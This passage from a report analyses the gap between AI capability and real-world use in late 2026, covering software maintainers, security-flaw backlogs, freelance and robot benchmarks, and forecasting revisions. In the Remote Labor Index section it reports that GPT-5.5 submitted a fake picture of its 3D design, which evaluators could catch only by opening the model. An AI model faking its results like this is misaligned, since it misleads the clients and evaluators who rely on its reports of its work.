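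The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45. Newer technologies had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. The method is rough, however. Nearly a third of the estimates had a country adopting a technology more than ten years before it was invented, and the economists discarded those.

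These lags also include much more than the time from demonstration to first use. Most of the 47-year average is the time a technology took to reach other countries, many of them poor. The wait for Americans to use an American invention should be much shorter.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their shortest lags depend a good deal on which starting event they chose, as the table shows.

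| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954: silicon solar cell at Bell Labs | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973: General Motors prototype | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978: first reliable multi-megawatt turbine | 23 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991: launch in Finland | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001: public service in Japan | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009: commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

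The measured lag for solar power starts in a laboratory, while the lag for 4G starts when customers could buy it. The 4G lag also ends early, because the data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Electric cars were on sale around 1900, so counting from then would add about seventy years to their lag.

Two other features of the data make lags for recent technologies look shorter than they are. No country's lag for a network that opened in 2009 could have reached fifty years by 2023, so the slowest countries are missing from that network's average. Fink and colleagues also chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which excludes failures. Lags have probably shortened, since the internet's average of 6 years is so far below the telephone's 51, but the data exaggerate how much.

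A technology can also arrive in a country without being used heavily there. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt new technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives rough figures for AI. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors.

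These ranges are not fully comparable because the coding range starts when a company releases a product, while the medical range starts at a research result. Some of the extra time in medicine is product development that the coding range leaves out.

### What the fast cases had in common

Four conditions come up repeatedly in the fast cases: errors do little harm, users can check the output, the ability is added to software people already have, and nobody has to approve it.

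| Case | Time to use | Cheap errors | Output the user can check | Existing software | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | about 2 years | Usually | Rarely | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold database | under 8 months | Usually | Partly | Yes | No |
| Coding assistants | 1 to 4 years from release | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radiology AI | partial use after 10 years | No | Yes, by rereading the scan | Partly | Yes |
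| Watson for cancer | none at MD Anderson | No | Only by a specialist | No | Yes, by the hospital |
| Driverless taxis | about 13 years | No | No | No | Varies by state |
| Theorem provers, from 1956 | decades | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Neural translation spread although most of its users could not check it. For a tourist reading a menu, the worst likely result of an error is a meal they don't like. A hospital that relied on the same software for consent forms would be taking a much greater risk. The harm an error can do depends on the use as well as the technology, so one system can spread quickly in some uses and slowly in others.

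AlphaFold's predictions are hard to check directly because determining one structure in a laboratory can take a year or more. But the program gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, so biologists know which parts to distrust.

Theorem provers met the first two conditions better than any other case in the table, yet mathematicians waited decades for them, because favourable conditions shorten the wait only once the technology can do the task.

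Seven cases cannot settle which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. Where mistakes have serious consequences, regulators demand approval and buyers demand proof. It is also easy to find features that the fast cases share once we know which cases were fast. The seriousness of errors is the most likely root cause, since it explains most of the demand for checks and approval, but this conclusion is based on judgement, not measurement.

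### Can AI shorten its own lag?

Some researchers expect the AI of the 2020s to break the historical pattern because it can do many tasks through one product. Waymo had to bring cars and maps to each new city, while a chatbot's developer can add an ability overnight for all its existing users.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic added web search in March 2025, and use rose within months. By August, the share of conversations that involved searching databases and other electronic sources had risen from 0.03% to 0.49%, which is still only about one in 200. The data come from the company that sells Claude and cover only its own users, who are probably quicker than most people to try new features.

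The other part of the argument is that AI can build what it needs to be useful. In the past, skilled workers figured out how to fit new technology into a workplace. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might now do this itself and so speed up its own spread.

Formal mathematics is the best example so far, since AI agents now do the formalising that people once did by hand. Software security is a weaker example, because language models in DARPA's 2025 contest did only part of the preparation that Trail of Bits' engineers had done themselves for zlib.

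In both examples the missing piece was text that a computer could test, but much of what holds firms back is different. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background information, which some firms could supply only by modernising their data systems and collecting knowledge from their staff. An AI agent could help more easily with modernising data systems than with collecting staff knowledge.

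*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reviews earlier studies of AI agents, which found barriers such as old proprietary systems, confidentiality, unpredictable output and unclear responsibility for mistakes. AI can plausibly reduce the trouble with old systems by writing the software that connects them, but better code doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

*The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that because the best models are available to every firm, differences in results must come from the firms' own ability to absorb new technology. This conclusion is too strong, because two firms with the same model may have different tasks, and the model may be much better at one firm's tasks than the other's. Still, a shared model cannot by itself explain why one of two similar firms succeeds and the other fails.

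Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to make an irreversible investment. Suppose a company can spend $10 million rebuilding its operations around today's AI and save $4 million a year, while next year's AI will save $8 million a year but require another $10 million rebuild. Over three years, building now and keeping that system nets $2 million, waiting a year to build nets $6 million, and building in both years breaks even.

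The answer changes if the company can design its operations so that it can switch to a new model without a second rebuild. Building now then yields $10 million, which is better than waiting. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on how easily firms can replace one model with another. This is easy with chatbots and coding assistants but usually harder in factories and hospitals.

Better AI could also meet more resistance from people who lose income to it. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models doctors or hospitals that earn money by reviewing cases, where AI lowers their costs but also removes some reviews. While the AI is weak, the savings exceed the lost income, and providers may adopt more of it than is good for patients. Under some payment conditions, once the AI passes a certain level of ability, each improvement costs them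 more in lost reviews than it saves. They then adopt less than patients would want, and the gap grows as the AI improves.

Both models are theoretical, and neither shows how common such situations are. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the gap between what the technology can do and how much it is used will close quickly, which might happen if firms hurry to adopt it once they see competitors gain.

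The claim that AI shortens its own lag between demonstration and impact is stronger when the remaining work is software than when it is getting permission. A more capable version of Theori's security tool would not have solved the problem for the infrastructure operators who could not get approval to use it.

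## How far does use trail ability for the AI systems of 2026?

As of late 2026, AI systems can do many things that few people rely on them to do. The gap varies considerably between writing software, finding security flaws, completing paid projects and controlling robots. Researchers have tested ability in each area, but the results quickly go out of date. The most careful studies of software cover models from 2024 and 2025, which the models on sale in December 2026 easily outperform.

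### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a standard programming test of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the project's code, and a program marks the change correct if it passes a set of tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how many such changes the people who run the projects would accept.

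METR had four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes, all but 31 of which had passed the automatic tests. Five models had written them, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

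Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with AI-written security patches.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a rejected change. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. Their acceptance rate seemed to rise about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores did. That difference is smaller, and could be chance, when counting only the models that led the field when they came out.

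Measuring whether AI makes programmers faster has become harder. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who listed their tasks in advance. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and that the 47 newcomers needed 4% less. The true effect could be anywhere from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

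METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because the trial missed cases where AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

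The trial provides little evidence about speed but good evidence of deployment. Programmers who give up paid work because they don't want to work without a tool have come to depend on it.

Use is heaviest inside the AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, cites OpenAI's report that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Neither figure measures impact, because the agents' effort includes attempts that staff throw away, and a model that writes twice as many lines as needed raises AI's share of the code without getting more done.

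Checking the work of AI models now looks like the main obstacle to using them in software. A model may need only minutes to produce a change that passes the tests, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept it. AI companies can handle this checking more easily than volunteer projects because they pay their reviewers, who can also tell an agent to try again.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

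Computer security has the best public record of how far use trails ability. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix important software before attackers had equally capable models. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

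Anthropic also searched open-source software for vulnerabilities itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers of reports and patches for May, and the Anthropic (2026) dashboard gives the November figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
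| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the backlog tripled. Some of the reports in it don't need a fix, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw is not worth fixing. But outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, so false alarms probably make up only a small part of the backlog.

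The number of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck, which sells security data, gives a count of 217 for early November, but this covers only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard gives a total of 629. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, reported a similar mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* about two months earlier, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic later removed many duplicate findings, which lowered some of its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). By either count, only a small fraction of the reported flaws had been fixed.

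Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with fifty reports and time for five needs to know which five matter, so inflated ratings make the backlog harder to work through.

Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Reviewers have to reproduce each flaw, assess it and write a report, and then a volunteer has to design a fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

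Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a tool that ran on a weaker model than Mythos Preview. These are Anthropic's figures, and they don't show how serious the flaws were. But these customers could approve repairs to their own code and had paid staff to make them, and they got further with a weaker model. This suggests that organisation is the main obstacle in open-source security.

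Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews how much of this was new. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

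The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, and the maintainers confirmed only a minor one. Epoch suspects that the practical advance was mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both save reviewers' time, which defenders are short of. However, the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' suggests that the judgement still needs work.

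Attackers can use the same abilities without waiting for a maintainer. As foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treated attacks with AI as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes real ones, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. How much such groups gain against good defences is unknown. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, according to Quinn, the institute could not tell whether the model could do meaningful harm to well-defended systems.

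### Whole projects and single tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete a freelance job that a client would pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real commissions in fields such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare each result with the original professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

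The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% and the runner-up 8.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026).

Part of the July gain came from the software around the model. One agent did the work while another, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, listed the faults and sent the work back. The evaluators also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the other models. At a success rate of 16%, a buyer who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $930 for each acceptable result, compared with about $600 for the average freelance commission. At 41%, the buyer would pay about $360, but would still have to check which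 results were acceptable.

Checking an AI system's work can take skill. In one 3D-modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its design, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges to save money, the judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of almost three.

Single office tasks look much easier for AI than the projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, matched or beat the expert in 83% of comparisons. The best Remote Labor Index score at the time was about 4%.

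Both tests use real paid work, so the difference in scores must come mostly from the kind of work and how the testers set it up. A GDPval task supplies the files and instructions the model needs and typically ends in a document, a spreadsheet or slides. A freelance commission may end in an animated film, where the model has to detect that a movement looks wrong. Depending on which score they saw, a reader in March 2026 could have concluded that AI was ready for nearly all office work or for almost none.

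The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to an ordinary job, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026)) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% of the available marks on average. In a follow-up article, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch ran the test in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

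Work that earns 65% of the marks may be useful or useless, depending on how easy its faults are to find. A colleague can label a chart axis in a minute, but if there is a wrong number somewhere in an article, the colleague has to check every number.

Limited ability is therefore still the main obstacle for whole projects, although that obstacle is shrinking quickly. For single tasks, people use AI much less than its ability would allow. In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported that language models could in principle speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while people used Claude at work for 33% of them.

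That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. It leaves out people who use other companies' models, and the 94% comes from researchers' judgements in 2023 about what models could do, without tests of how well they did it. But adoption is furthest along in computing, so even a generous correction would leave a large gap in other fields. Epoch's staff had to write down what each job required before a model could attempt it, which suggests one reason for the gap. Most offices haven't done that, and the work falls to them rather than to the model's developer.

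### Robots that can play the piano but not do the laundry

Until recently, language models could do little with robots. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from late November. The company, which compares AI models, had each model control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

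GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied widely by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and all three models always walked to a goal without knocking into a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and the models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts on the other five tasks, which include the dishwasher task.

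A household would get little from a robot with this mixture of skills, because people want help with the dishes and the laundry. A factory might get more, since it can arrange the work around what the robot does well, as Mercedes-Benz did when it tested a robot on sorting metal brackets.

Success rates are lower on real robots, but the pattern is similar. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 量子位. The newer model was also the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier systems had failed to do in 143 attempts.

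Speed and cost are further behind. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in another benchmark with real robots, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That is about $230 an hour, many times what a warehouse worker earns. Playground, which runs a ranking of robot software, calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten tasks on the same benchmark within a year, at about $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter.

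The main obstacle for robots is still ability, followed by cost. If cost and failures fall together, as Playground expects, the price per task could stop mattering before the robots are reliable enough to work unattended. A company that wanted to use them would still have to buy the machines and rearrange the work.

### Businesses, workers and profits

A quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day.

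These figures are more consistent than they seem. Most businesses are small, so a count of firms gives little weight to large employers, and some people use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted one. Of the two Gallup numbers, the 16% is the better measure of deployment, because someone who uses a chatbot three times a year hardly depends on it.

Effects on profit are harder to find. In McKinsey's survey of companies, published in August 2026, the share that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, looked at company accounts instead. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were both flat across 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms, according to Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*.

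Flat margins are weak evidence that AI saves nothing. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may push prices down by the same amount. Firms may also be in the dip of the J-curve, paying for reorganisation that has not yet produced anything. Revenue per worker is better evidence, because firms whose staff produced much more would normally take in more per worker unless prices fell just as fast. The simplest explanation is that a minority of workers use AI heavily, mostly for part of their job, and that the savings are too small to show in the accounts of a large company.

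The accounts also lag behind current models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, and by early December no company had published results for a full quarter with either. We cannot tell from the surveys whether firms are failing to use current models or had only weaker ones when they were surveyed.

### Which gaps are closing

A low score can double while the system fails almost as often as before, so the halving time, which tracks failures, gives a fairer comparison.

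| Measure | Earlier | Later | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% in October 2025 | 16.1% in July 2026 | more than three years |
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 16.1% in July 2026 | 41.3% in November 2026 | about eight months |
| XDOF's 16 tasks on real robots, OpenAI's models | 19.6% in September 2026 | 41.2% in November 2026 | about four months |
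| Reported open-source flaws that maintainers have fixed | 6% in May 2026 | 12% in November 2026 | about four and a half years |

The robot and freelance figures are each based on a single interval between two models, and the remaining failures may be harder to fix. Even so, robots' ability is improving fastest. The last row measures people's work rather than a machine's. Progress there is slow partly because Anthropic kept sending maintainers new reports while they dealt with the old ones.

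Fast progress in ability can widen the gap between ability and use rather than close it. This will probably happen with robots, because companies have to build, sell and install them one workplace at a time.

Use is catching up fastest in software. In early 2025 METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Within a year METR had more trouble recruiting for its trial, because a growing share of programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Programmers could adopt each new model the day it came out, and they already had tests, version histories for undoing mistakes, and the habit of reviewing one another's code. Mathematicians had a similar advantage once they could check proofs in Lean. Companies that use AI to repair their own software are moving almost as quickly, while the volunteers who maintain open-source projects are falling further behind, although both have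 access to the same models.

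## How should a forecaster read a new demonstration?

A demonstration may come months before practical use, as AlphaFold's did in 2020, or more than a decade before, as Boss's did in 2007. A simple rule, such as doubling every published estimate, would help only if past forecasts had been wrong in the same direction.

### Errors in both directions

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, partly to test the view that the field always promises too much. He found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

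Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the early hype about AI. Herbert Simon is often quoted as saying in 1960 that machines could do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting average human intelligence in machines in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to opinion at the time. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. Forecasters who adjust today's predictions by the size of the famous misses will therefore adjust too much.

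Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He did underestimate SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he began and 582 times eight years later.

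Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", so slow progress cannot make them wrong. He said electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction was correct but did little to help a carmaker decide how many to build.

Brooks's hardest case is his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's passengers would say they already have one. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks replies that remote staff advise the cars and that gig workers close doors passengers leave open. But in the same post he counts services with remote help when he assesses his prediction that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Counting those services does not hurt that forecast, but it would threaten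 the first one. A forecaster should write down before the event what will count.

### A test that fell in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. Less than six months later, those scores no longer looked like evidence of a deep limit, as they reasonably could have at launch.

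ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September, gives two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. It also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two changes for an earlier model. Faisal (2026) reports the end-of-year scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

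| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the surrounding software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's score in the standard setup was already more than sixty times the best score in March. The standard setup is the fairer way to compare models, but the adapted one is closer to what customers can get, since they can turn on the same settings.

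A forecaster can't tell from a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when anyone will use the ability, because no employer needs its puzzles solved. ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a very low score may be a poor reason to predict a long wait, especially when the test is new and nobody has tuned a system for it.

### What do driverless cars teach?

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (January 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee compared the mood of the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. That May, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee was excited because he thought large-scale commercial use was close. More than eight years later, Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,000 cars.

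A plausible reason for the delay after a demonstration is that engineers solve the problem everyone regards as the main obstacle, then find a series of smaller ones, each of which is enough to prevent use. For example, neural networks learned to recognise pedestrians, but self-driving cars still had trouble merging into heavy traffic.

One of several lessons a forecaster could draw from this history is that supervised automation spreads first. Cars that steered themselves while a driver watched reached ordinary buyers years before driverless taxis arrived, which suggests that AI assistants will spread well before AI replaces whole jobs. In software, as of 2026, AI assistants are widely used but have not replaced whole jobs.

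Another distinction is how much harm a mistake does. A car can kill someone with one wrong turn, while a theorem prover can fail a thousand times and use up only computing time. On this view, cars are a good reference class for surgery or household robots and a bad one for mathematics. Events since Lee wrote support the distinction. AI went from an Olympiad gold medal to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, while robots still don't load dishwashers reliably in ordinary homes.

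Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also believed that "this time is different".

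His main software example, Linux, fits the twenty-year figure, but Google's switch to neural translation and the launch of ChatGPT don't, because their users had nothing to install. The figure is more believable for firms that must rebuild their operations around the software.

### From a benchmark to a job

The AI Futures Project tries to estimate directly the work that remains after a demonstration. Its research published alongside *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) first estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research-engineering tasks. It then added time for each difference between the benchmark and the job, such as working in a large codebase, working without ready-made feedback, and doing it all cheaply and quickly enough.

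Listing the gaps between a benchmark result and real-world automation is better than treating the benchmark date as the date of automation, because a critic can dispute each gap separately. But the list has no natural end. A forecaster who forgets a gap will predict too early a date, and the method gives no way to detect the omission.

The group's later model relied on time horizons, the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and replacing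 them would need an uplift of 5, the remainder has to grow from 0.5 to 4. That is three doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every six months.

Uplift figures reflect the actual job more closely than benchmark scores do, but they usually come from programmers' own estimates, which may overstate how much the tools help.

The group has also checked its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they put it at about 75%. There have been few chances to make such checks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

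### The revisions of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than go without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

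Their main evidence was METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, which included internal data and interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many test results into one score. That score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the recent extra speed came from AI doing research work.

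The AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI had sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which is added to the baseline of 1. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The revision depends heavily on two uncertain estimates, the new pace and AI's share of the gain. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not find surprising, and AI accounted for half of the gain, AI's speed-up would be only 1.15 times. The published report also leaves out the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. The score mostly measures performance on tasks with clear goals and checkable results, so a gap remains between benchmark performance and real jobs.

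The group backs its date with several extrapolations, which range from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them extend the same recent acceleration or rely on Anthropic's own reports, so they provide less support than the same number of independent estimates would.

Forecasters can also learn from the direction of revisions. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date moved slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. A forecaster who expects the next revision to move the date earlier again should move it now. Three moves in one direction may be chance, but they may also mean that the earlier forecasts responded too slowly.

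Patel changed his mind for a different reason. He had watched AI go from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years, and concluded that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is good at. Researchers try many ideas and can quickly measure which ones work. When they train a model to predict text, for instance, they can test it on text it has never seen. Patel concedes that GPT-6 still can't edit his videos, but he expects narrow progress in AI research to remove such limits later.

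A critic he quotes, Cindy Wu, objects that someone first has to define a measurement that systems can't game. ARC-AGI-3 partly supports her objection. The test was new in March, but by September it was close to useless for ranking the best adapted systems, and its makers are already designing a successor. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. If people must keep inventing good tests, that work could limit the pace.

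Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to whether better AI could keep finding more efficient methods, each speeding up the search for the next, if computing power stayed roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

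Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, another AI researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

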